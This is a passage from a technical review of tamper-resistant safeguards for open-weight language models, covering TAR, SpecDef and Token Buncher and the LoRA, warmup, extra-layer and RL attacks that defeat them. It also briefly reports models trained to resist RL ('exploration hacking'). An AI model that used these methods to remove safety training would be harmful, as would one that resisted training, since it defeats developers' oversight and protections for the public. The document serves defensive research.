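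A LoRA attack had already largely succeeded against TAR in the original paper. Its settings were identical to those of another attack, except that it trained a LoRA module instead of all the weights. Qi and colleagues got the same result. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the weakness to the choice of simulated attacks, all of which trained every weight and none of which used warmup. They expect that developers could fix it by simulating the missing kinds of attack, and they had some success doing this with an earlier version of TAR. Accuracy reached 58.7% under attacks that combined training on the retain set with training on the forget set, and fell to 29.7% after they added a similar attack to the outer loop.

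### Exploding gradients

Qi and colleagues investigated why a gentler schedule made such a difference. When they attacked TAR with the original settings, the gradients in the first few steps were extremely large and the loss spiked. They suspect these gradients changed the weights in large, unintended ways and broke the model before it could relearn anything. With a longer warmup, the first weight changes were much smaller, the spike mostly disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. TAR may therefore have worked mainly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, in which case anything that stabilizes those steps would undo it.

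Tamirisa and colleagues' own results fit this diagnosis. They reported that whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on the retained subjects was also low, so the attack had damaged the whole model. Such damage would also explain why, with the outer loop alone, fine-tuning on biology lowered the biology score.

The large-gradient explanation needs some refinement, because these attacks used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient 100 times larger doesn't produce a change 100 times larger. It seems more likely that the loss curves so sharply around TAR's released weights that steps of a normal size overshoot. Warmup would help under either explanation.

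The same cause might explain the success of LoRA. A LoRA module is the product of two matrices, one of which normally starts at zero, so the module has no effect at first and its effect grows gradually. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found experimentally that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The attacks on TAR used the same rates for both, which made the LoRA attack the gentler of the two. This is an inference, and the TAR team's explanation, that the defense was never trained against LoRA, could also be right. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so training a defense against one may prepare it poorly for the other.

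### The limits of slowing an attacker down

TAR does slow attackers down. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many steps it took to bring biology accuracy on WMDP above 60%:

| Learning rate | No defense | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 33 | 76 |
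| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 23 | 66 |

At the four higher learning rates, the attacker needed about three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model. Some of this difference is because the TAR model started lower, at 29% compared with 48%. An attacker who tried several learning rates would need at most 126 steps at any of those four.

The paper, whose first author also led the work on RepNoise, asks how far a defender could take this approach. Its starting point is a standard result about optimization. Let L be the smoothness constant, which is at least as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps guaranteed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is about

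√(2L × d² ÷ ε)

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A defender can try to increase d or L, or trap the attacker in a bad local minimum. Rosati and colleagues argue that bad minima are rare and hard to find, and that d is small because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves curvature.

A developer can increase the curvature of a model's loss without changing what the model does. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, with both equal to 1. If the developer changes u to 1,000 and v to 0.001, every output stays the same. But with a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to v is proportional to u², so it becomes a million times larger. A learning rate low enough to keep v from overshooting will then barely move u.

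Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef, a defense based on this principle. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (the largest factors by which each matrix stretches its input) and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning wrecked the model at all five learning rates. The defense itself changed scores on general benchmarks by about a point or less across the multipliers tested. Three optimizers designed to cope with curvature failed to get around it once the multiplier was high enough. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of training data.

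They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defense. The proof assumes that inputs have a maximum size and that the network's non-linear parts amplify signals and gradients only to a limited degree, which is roughly true of standard language models. Under these assumptions, the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs alone is to change the weight matrices. The main theorem concerns the cost of reversing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n layers. By inserting at most (k − 1) × n extra linear layers, the attacker can reduce it to

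M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs. If the defender has raised M to 1,000,000, an attacker who chooses k = 3 brings it down to 100 and adds at most two layers for each original one. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but the k they need grows only with the logarithm of M, so the defender gains little by choosing an enormous multiplier.

Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with one defended layer matched the theory. One extra layer was enough to restore fast learning against a multiplier of 100,000, and three were enough against a multiplier of a billion. When the researchers defended every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger to overcome a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times larger for ten million, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter a hobbyist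 but probably wouldn't deter a government.

The theorem doesn't rule out every defense. It doesn't cover attackers who could train a model from scratch or copy its abilities by distillation, and it applies only to defenses that work through high curvature. Rosati and colleagues reject the alternatives, including flat loss landscapes, with arguments and experiments rather than the theorem, so a defense that places the model on a plateau remains more of an open question. TAR doesn't exactly fit the theorem's definition either, because it changes the model's outputs, but a longer warmup still defeated it. The paper also leaves open whether a developer could slow training only on chosen kinds of data, and whether hardware checks or encryption could provide the guarantees that slower training can't.

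None of the assumptions concern what the attacker is trying to teach the model. So if a developer used high curvature to slow agentic training, an attacker could reverse it by the same method, with the same increase in model size.

### Ordinary settings might be enough

The first prediction is that a TAR-style safeguard against agentic training would fail under ordinary training settings, possibly even when nobody intends to attack it. The original failure probably came from instability in the first training steps, which isn't specific to factual knowledge.

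Some of the relevant settings are already routine. *TUDUM* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish. Before RL, its developers fine-tuned the model with LoRA and a cosine schedule, for reasons unrelated to any safeguard. *ToolBrain* (2025), a framework for training agents to use tools by RL, includes LoRA because RL on long multi-step tasks takes so much compute. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its TRL training library, explains how to set LoRA up and reports that it uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

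RL training has its own stabilizers. Gernitis's 2026 Stanford student report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, lists three for training a model on math problems: a cap on gradient size, a limit on how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Even so, training collapsed in every configuration with one of the study's three reward types. People who train models by RL therefore have good reasons to stabilize training whether or not the model has a safeguard.

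These measures would not all help an attacker equally. Among the settings mentioned here, researchers have shown that they can break TAR only with LoRA or with the longer warmup and cosine decay. Capping gradients might help less, since AdamW already adjusts for their size. The penalty for drifting could even help the defender, because it keeps the attacker's model close to the safeguarded one. Not all training uses warmup, either. Thinking Machines Lab used a constant learning rate without it in its experiments, including those with RL.

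The TAR paper showed that users could still train its model on something harmless. Fine-tuning on economics raised the model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated. Rosati and colleagues' results suggest that TAR resists fine-tuning at very low rates but not at moderate ones. A company that customized a safeguarded model at a more typical rate might therefore remove the safeguard by accident, especially if its data were closer to agentic work than economics is to biology.

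A developer could respond by adding warmup, LoRA and many shuffles to the simulated attacks. This would probably help, as adding the combined attack did for Tamirisa and colleagues, but it would take a lot of compute. The biology examples in TAR's simulated attacks were only about 256 tokens long, while the trajectories in LIMI averaged 42,400. With the same number of examples per step, each simulated step would process about 166 times as many tokens, and TAR's outer loop involved 48,000 such steps. The developer could use excerpts or shorter tasks, but then the safeguard might not resist training on long tasks.

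This prediction's weakest assumption is that a new safeguard would depend on the same instability. The diagnosis comes from the training curves of one released model, and a developer who knew about this weakness could design a safeguard to avoid it. The evidence about ordinary settings is also indirect, because *TUDUM* and Gernitis trained models to reason, not to act as agents. However, developers of long-running agents have at least as much reason to avoid unstable training.

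### Low-rank updates for skills and for facts

The second prediction concerns LoRA. The evidence mostly suggests that small updates can teach a model to act as an agent as well as restore facts, so LoRA matters more than it would if they could only restore facts.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on math problems, even at rank 1, where it can change each weight matrix in only one direction. In a larger experiment on harder problems, models trained with either method learned to backtrack and check their own work, which agents also need to do.

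Their explanation is that RL provides very little information. An attempt at a problem may contain thousands of tokens, but its reward is roughly one bit, right or wrong. In one of their experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 module for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store everything the model could learn from the reward.

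Gernitis tested this explanation by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with increasingly informative rewards, given for the final answer alone, each reasoning step, or each token. If information were the constraint, the richer rewards should have required a higher rank. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases. With rewards for final answers alone, rank 1 reached 55.0% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 55.3%. Gernitis concludes that RL was nudging the model to use a skill it already had. The tests used only 100 problems, so they could have missed small differences between ranks.

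The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also finds LoRA surprisingly competitive in RL. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives a more cautious account, in which LoRA matches full fine-tuning "in certain cases" and is less well understood in RL than in SFT.

Studies of agents are fewer and less consistent. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to call tools. When the training and test data came from the same source, SFT with LoRA beat both RL and SFT followed by RL in 15 of 18 comparisons. In a further analysis, LoRA also outperformed full fine-tuning, which they attribute to LoRA preserving more of the models' existing agentic behavior. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) trained a model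 to plan which searches to run before answering a question about an image. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, but only the model trained with LoRA could still answer ordinary questions about images.

By contrast, *MoRAgent* (2025) finds that applying LoRA directly to agents often gives significantly worse results than full fine-tuning, and suggests that learning several capabilities at once is difficult with a low-rank update. This is the best evidence that the prediction might be wrong, since long tasks require planning, tool use and error recovery together. But the paper addresses the problem by dividing the work among several small modules with different roles, and an attacker could do the same. Poor settings may also explain some of the results unfavorable to LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab found that applying LoRA only to a model's attention layers, a common practice following the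 original LoRA paper, worked significantly worse than applying it to the other main layers.

For SFT, the amount of data matters more. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded its capacity. A rough calculation suggests that agentic datasets can fall on either side of that limit. The LoRA attacks on TAR used rank 16, which means about 44 million parameters for a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Gernitis cites an estimate that networks store about two bits per parameter, so the module could hold about 88 million bits. The LIMI trajectories contain about 3.3 million tokens, so the module would have about 26 bits per token. Identifying any token in Llama 3's vocabulary takes only 17 bits, so the module could in principle store the whole set word for word. The 200 billion tokens of trajectories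 used to train Youtu-LLM would far exceed its capacity, and even a rank-256 module would have less than a hundredth of a bit per token.

LoRA can also teach a model new facts, but learning them uses up the adapter's capacity in a way that learning a general method doesn't. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) describes a trade-off between the number of parameters in a module and how much text it can reproduce. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) found that the more new facts Llama 3.1 8B learned through LoRA, the worse it did on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

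Models are also bad at using facts they learn through fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), models recalled at least 98% of the facts that fine-tuning had added. But they scored only 8% to 18% on questions that required combining those facts, in every run with 100 or more facts. The paper examines this gap for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, so it isn't specific to low-rank updates. It suggests that an attacker who has to restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning may end up with a model that can't reason with the facts it recalls.

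So if a developer managed to remove hazardous facts completely, LoRA would have limited ability to restore them. It defeated TAR because most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. A safeguard against agentic training would have to leave planning, coding and math abilities in place, and LoRA seems well suited to teaching a model to combine abilities it already has. LoRA should therefore defeat this kind of safeguard too, and the failure could be worse for agentic skill than for facts.

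This inference is weakest where it moves from math and tool calls to long tasks. The RL experiments used problems that a model solves in a single response, and the Qwen3 models could already call tools before Laskar and colleagues trained them. A model that had never acted as an agent might need more trajectories than a small module can learn from. The attacker could then raise the rank or train all the weights, but this would cost more. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* reports that full fine-tuning of even a 7-billion-parameter model can take over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. A safeguard that resisted only LoRA would therefore still prevent some people from carrying out the attack.

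## Training by reward instead of by example

RepNoise, TAR and most other published defenses assume that attackers fine-tune the model on examples of the behavior they want. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop a released model from acquiring forbidden capabilities, and its analysis also assumes SFT. But developers now train agents largely by RL, which requires tasks and a way to score attempts, not examples. Several defenses fail for this reason. RL also gives the defender an opportunity, because it can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

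### What each kind of training needs

In SFT, the attacker supplies a task x and the wanted answer y*. One training step changes the weights by

η × ∇ log p(y* | x)

where p(y* | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate. It doesn't matter whether the model would ever have produced y* by itself.

In RL, the model makes n attempts at the task, y₁ to yₙ, and a scorer gives each one a reward Rᵢ. With GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the step is roughly

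η × average of (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where R̄ is the average reward in the group. Attempts that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely. If every attempt fails, Rᵢ − R̄ is zero for all of them and the rewards don't move the weights at all.

Suppose that an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that it succeeds with probability p. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of 16:

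| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups needed to get one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 7 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 1.2 |

An attacker whose model succeeds 0.1% of the time can still make progress, but most of the compute goes to groups of attempts from which the model learns nothing. Longer tasks take more compute per success. If each attempt were as long as the average LIMI trajectory, 42,400 tokens, one success would take about 42 million tokens at the 0.1% rate and about 42 billion at a rate of one in a million.

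### Harmful RL compared with harmful SFT

*Token Buncher* compared the two kinds of training as ways to make a model answer harmful requests. For RL, the attacker had 4,000 harmful requests and a small model that scored how harmful each answer was. For SFT, the attacker also needed harmful answers to imitate. Both attacks took less than an hour on two graphics processors. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

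| Attack | Harmful answers | Grade-school math | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| SFT, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| SFT, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| RL | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The harmful answers are responses to 313 dangerous requests. WMDP-evil is a set of WMDP questions rewritten to have an openly malicious purpose, so a model must both agree to help and know the answer.

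With SFT, the attacker had to choose between a model that still refused most requests and one that was much worse at math. RL produced the most harmful model and left its math ability almost unchanged. The pattern was similar with LoRA and on two other models, although Ministral-8B lost little of its math ability at the two lower SFT learning rates. The difference is probably because RL reinforces answers the model wrote itself, while SFT trains it to imitate answers written by someone else.

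The comparison may be too favorable to RL, because how much SFT damages general ability depends on what the model imitates. Here the model imitated harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and better-written answers might have done less damage. In the LIMI experiment, SFT on good trajectories made GLM-4.5 a better agent. Still, preserving general ability matters more when training a model to act as an agent than when training it to give harmful answers, because a long task requires planning, coding and reading together.

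*Token Buncher* also used RL to attack models protected by four defenses built against SFT. All four stopped working within 50 training steps. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time with RepNoise, 71.9% with SEAM (a defense meant to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning), 68.7% with CTRAP, and 57.2% with Booster.

### Making every attempt the same

The defense in *Token Buncher* exploits RL's need for variety. If a model answers a harmful request with the same refusal every time, all the attempts get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. The developers therefore lower the model's entropy on harmful requests. (TAR does the opposite, training for high entropy on hazardous text after an attack.) They prove that, if rewards are bounded and the model hasn't yet moved far from where it started,

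size of the RL gradient ≤ C × √H

where H is the model's average entropy and C is a constant. The reason is that the gradient for each token depends on the difference between the token the model picked and the probabilities it gave to all tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, the model almost always picks it and the difference is close to zero. Reducing entropy by a factor of 100 lowers the limit on the gradient by a factor of 10. This limit doesn't apply to SFT, where the attacker chooses the text and the model doesn't have to produce it first.

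Simply training the model to have low entropy on a set of harmful requests did not generalize well. After an RL attack, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time, because some unfamiliar requests produced varied responses. The developers had more success when they used RL for the defense too, rewarding the model for low entropy on 10,000 harmful requests and for staying close to its original behavior on 800 ordinary ones.

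They also trained the model to put 99% of the probability on each token of a refusal and spread the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal then amplifies this random noise, and the model starts to produce gibberish.

In tests on three models with four RL algorithms, the defended models gave harmful answers no more than 2% of the time after the attack. Training for 500 steps instead of 100 made little difference. The defense lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school math by less than two points. In a test on the 3-billion-parameter version, users could still improve the model's math with RL.

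The defense needs the noise. An attacker can add entropy to the reward, so that varied answers score higher. This raised the rate of harmful answers to 71.9% when the defense had no noise. With noise, the rate stayed at 1.6%, and the attacked model also became much worse at math.

The defense was weaker against requests unlike those in its training data. When the attacker trained on requests that used role-play and invented scenarios, the rate rose to 14.1%. Adding a tenth of those requests to the defense data brought the rate down to zero, but a developer can't collect every kind of request in advance.

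SFT before RL was also a problem because it could make the model harmful again, though it reduced the model's math ability. *Token Buncher*'s developers suggest combining their method with a defense against SFT, such as SEAM, which made that reduction larger. However, defenses against SFT have a poor record. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept attacking models protected by six such defenses for three passes over the data, and all 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than the one released. The good results for *Token Buncher* also come from its own developers, as the early results for RepNoise and TAR did.

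This method would be hard to use against agentic training because it requires recognizing the forbidden requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that agentic datasets usually consist of ordinary, harmless tasks. A request to repair a program can be identical whether the user wants a single reply or an agent's work. If the developer lowered entropy on all such requests, the model would give every user the same stock answer.

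The developer could instead lower entropy only at the point where the model decides whether to call a tool, so that it almost never does. RL would then stall because the model would never start to act. But this would protect only one decision, and the defense's vulnerability to SFT suggests that a few demonstrations that begin with a tool call might be enough to reverse it. The main reason for doubt is that noise around the decision might make those demonstrations damage the model, as happened with harmful answers.

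### Turning gpt-oss towards agentic tasks

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, to see what a capable attacker could do. The company assumed an attacker with RL expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI relied mainly on RL. For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning about a question. For cybersecurity, it worked in a terminal on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

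OpenAI first used RL to stop the model from refusing. This reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

Further training with the browser substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool. The trained model scored about one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models tested, which included Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but OpenAI had not given the others the same training. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

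Training in the terminal helped much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack requires a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. SFT on successful attempts by a stronger model didn't help either.

OpenAI found that most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. More training did little to fix these weaknesses in general agentic skill, which didn't surprise OpenAI, because gpt-oss had been through a lot of agentic training before release.

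The study therefore shows RL pushing an open model further towards agentic work, but not turning a non-agent into an agent. A well-funded attacker failed to improve gpt-oss's performance on long cybersecurity tasks, but the model was probably already close to what this kind of training could achieve. A safeguarded model whose agentic skill was still in the weights would have much more to regain, so the attacker's failure is weak evidence that a safeguard would hold.

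OpenAI expects that continuing to release more capable open models safely will probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. A safeguard against agentic training would be one such method.

### When the model almost never succeeds

RL on real agentic tasks does stall when the model rarely succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs from SWE-bench. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and in nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed. The developers stabilized the training, but the average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at step 146, and the model had not learned to fix any new bugs.

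If those successes had been spread evenly across problems, a group of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success 56% of the time. They were probably concentrated on a few easy problems, so an average success rate can make RL look more promising than it is. The reward also came only at the end of each attempt, so it couldn't show which of about ten commands had mattered. More compute may not solve this, since *POPE* (2026) finds that training on hard problems stalls when the success rate is close to zero, even with larger batches or longer runs.

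A defender has more to gain from this with agentic skill than with short answers, because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a safeguard leaves the model with an 80% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task. The model will then finish a 50-step task with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about once in 70,000 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, fewer than one group in 4,000 would contain a success. The defender could therefore leave some of the skill intact, as long as the model is unreliable enough that it almost never finishes.

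Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that training models to avoid successful attempts can make them resist RL in roughly this way. But brief SFT on example records restored the models' abilities.

### Three ways to restore the signal

The attacker can start with easier tasks. The model that gets 80% of steps right will finish a 10-step task about 11% of the time, so 84% of groups will contain a success. If practice on short tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will finish 50-step tasks about 8% of the time. Then 72% of groups will contain a success, which is enough for the attacker to train on long tasks directly.

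*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this idea on a small puzzle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. It never succeeded at first, and four RL methods failed to teach it, including three that should have helped with rare rewards. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points each, ordinary RL taught the model to solve the large ones too.

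The difficulty of the extra puzzles mattered. Training on two-branch networks taught the model to check two branches and give up, which was useless on the large network. But a mixture of all sizes worked, so an attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which tasks are the right difficulty. Software tasks span a similar range, from correcting a typo to redesigning a program.

Partial rewards are another option, but they have to measure something the model can already achieve. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh gave rewards for individual steps. One estimated the value of a step by checking how often the model went on to succeed. It never did, so these rewards were also zero. The other used a stronger model to judge the steps. This did produce rewards, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words.

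Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had better results with programming puzzles in an invented language. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded it for the share of tests that each program passed. This reward alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

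*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such jumps mathematically. When the next level of difficulty is far beyond what a model can do, the model's reward stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. It is therefore risky to conclude that a safeguard works just because an RL attack has stalled. Anyone who stopped the programming experiment 400 steps into its final stage would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The longest RL attack on *Token Buncher* lasted 500 steps, only slightly longer than that plateau, so it could have missed a slightly later jump.

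Demonstrations are probably the attacker's best option. Even middling ones helped RL unlock password-locked models, and they only have to produce an agent that succeeds occasionally. If SFT on them raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the model still fails nine times out of ten, and a test of the safeguard might count that as a success for the defender. But the share of groups from which RL can learn rises from 1.6% to 81.5%.

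A safeguard that makes success rare would probably stall an attacker who used only RL on long tasks, but fail against one who began with demonstrations or easier tasks. This is an inference from puzzles, short programming problems and models whose hidden skills were still in their weights. The weakest assumption is that a few demonstrations would raise the success rate on tasks of 50 steps or more. If the model lacked the skill, the demonstrations would have to teach it first. A safeguard might also make the model worse at everything else as the attacker trained it, as *Token Buncher* did to some extent.

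### Which defense assumptions fail

Some assumptions behind existing defenses fail when the attacker uses RL, including the assumption that the attacker needs examples of the forbidden behavior. A developer who relies on good trajectories being scarce would get little protection, because a model can generate its own from tasks with checkable results. The attacker does have to build an environment in which the model can't cheat. OpenAI, for example, had to block websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges.

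A defense that resists SFT may not resist RL, as the results for RepNoise, SEAM, CTRAP and Booster show. The defender also can't count on the attack damaging the model's other abilities. SFT on harmful answers often damaged them, but RL left them mostly intact in undefended models.

*Token Buncher* did not include TAR in its comparison, and TAR might do better against RL than it did against SFT. TAR resisted at least 510 steps of SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. *Token Buncher* used the same rate for its RL attacks, and Sun and colleagues used half that rate. But the same learning rate can change the weights by different amounts in SFT and RL, and attackers who use LoRA can train at higher rates.

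Li, Wang and colleagues' method might also work against RL. They adjust the model so that text from a forbidden subject produces only small gradients in the parts of the network that would learn from it. The RL and SFT updates both contain the term ∇ log p, so shrinking it should slow both kinds of training. But their experiments concern factual knowledge, while the text an agent produces as it works is mostly ordinary code and prose. Shrinking the gradients on that text would conflict with customization, as RepNoise does.

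## How tests overstated the defenses and missed their damage

TAR looked much stronger in its developers' tests than it was, partly because they averaged over many similar attacks, asked questions in a single format and relied on one benchmark for each hazardous subject. In their experiments on hazardous knowledge, they checked for side effects only with multiple-choice questions, so they missed that the model could hardly do grade-school math any more. People testing safeguards against agentic training could easily repeat these mistakes, because agentic skill is harder to measure than knowledge.

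### Averaging over similar attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported TAR's resistance as an average over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that most of these were close variants of one another. Twenty fine-tuned the model on the same biology text and differed only in settings such as learning rate, optimizer and batch size. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and both got past the safeguard.

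Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% on the biology questions and two raise it to 65%. The average of 30.6% makes the defense look strong, but anyone who uses either successful attack recovers most of the knowledge. Adding ten more variants of the failed attacks would lower the average to 29.9% without making the model safer. The revised TAR paper still reports an average, now over 26 attacks, but it also shows each result and acknowledges that resistance to LoRA varies.

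Qi and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, who might remove a safeguard by accident, and attackers, who want to remove it. Testers could estimate the risk of accidents by averaging over a sample of the training that ordinary users do, but 20 variants of fine-tuning on hazardous biology are not such a sample. For deliberate attacks, only the most successful result matters.

### Prompt formats and answer letters

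The standard WMDP test gives the model a question as plain text and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, so the model never writes out an answer. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format, which is how people normally use the model, and the first released version of TAR mostly replied in sentences. When GPT-4o or human readers identified the option it had chosen, its accuracy was above 45%, compared with about 25% in the standard test.

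Smaller changes also mattered. With the answers still scored by letter, adding a single token that marks the start of the text raised the first version from 24.0% to 39.8%:

| Prompt | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain text with start token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format with start token | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

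The undefended model's score also depends on the format. It drops by about 20 points between the first row and the last, probably because a model in chat format tends to begin its reply with words instead of a letter. A defended model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended model's score in the same format.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. Their retain set included instructions and answers that contained a lot of the hazardous biology they were trying to remove, so training reinforced the same knowledge it was meant to suppress. These examples were written as requests to an assistant, which may be why the chat format brought the knowledge back. The team cleaned the data and trained the second version, which scores close to chance in every format but is also much worse at harmless biology.

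### One benchmark for a whole subject

A multiple-choice score such as WMDP can understate or overstate what an attacker would get from a model. Qi and colleagues note that a model with a low score might have lost the ability to pick the right letter but still be able to explain the answer. When Hu and colleagues retrained an RMU model, it could pick the right letter but not explain the answer.

A more direct test would ask for help with real weapons and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. They use an estimate instead:

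effective dangerous capability ≈ WMDP accuracy × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

They measure compliance on 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and separately check whether the model still answers harmless questions well. This helps distinguish a model that knows the answer and refuses from one that doesn't know it. The estimate is crude, though, because a model that guesses on every question and complies with every request would score 0.25 even if it had no dangerous knowledge.

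Dombrowski and colleagues applied the estimate to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The gap between the two scores grew with model size. Researchers have tested most defenses on models with about 8 billion parameters, which have less dangerous capability for a safeguard to block than larger models do.

### The damage TAR did

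Tamirisa and colleagues did report a cost. On the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and found much more serious damage:

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (competition math) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
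| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

MMLU shows the least damage because each answer is only one letter. To solve a math problem, a model has to write dozens of tokens that make sense together, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. These are also the better results from two prompt formats. When the prompt began with the start token, the second version solved none of the programming problems.

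Qi and colleagues also asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older model, GPT-2, to measure how fluent the answers were. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 3.8 means that GPT-2's prediction of each next token was as uncertain as a choice among 3.8 equally likely tokens. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the first version's 5.0 and the second version's 16.4. With the start token, the second version's score rose to 91.6. Perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and repetitive text can get a low score, but the second version's answers were plainly garbled. The cleaner training data made the safeguard more consistent but also spread its effects to ordinary biology.

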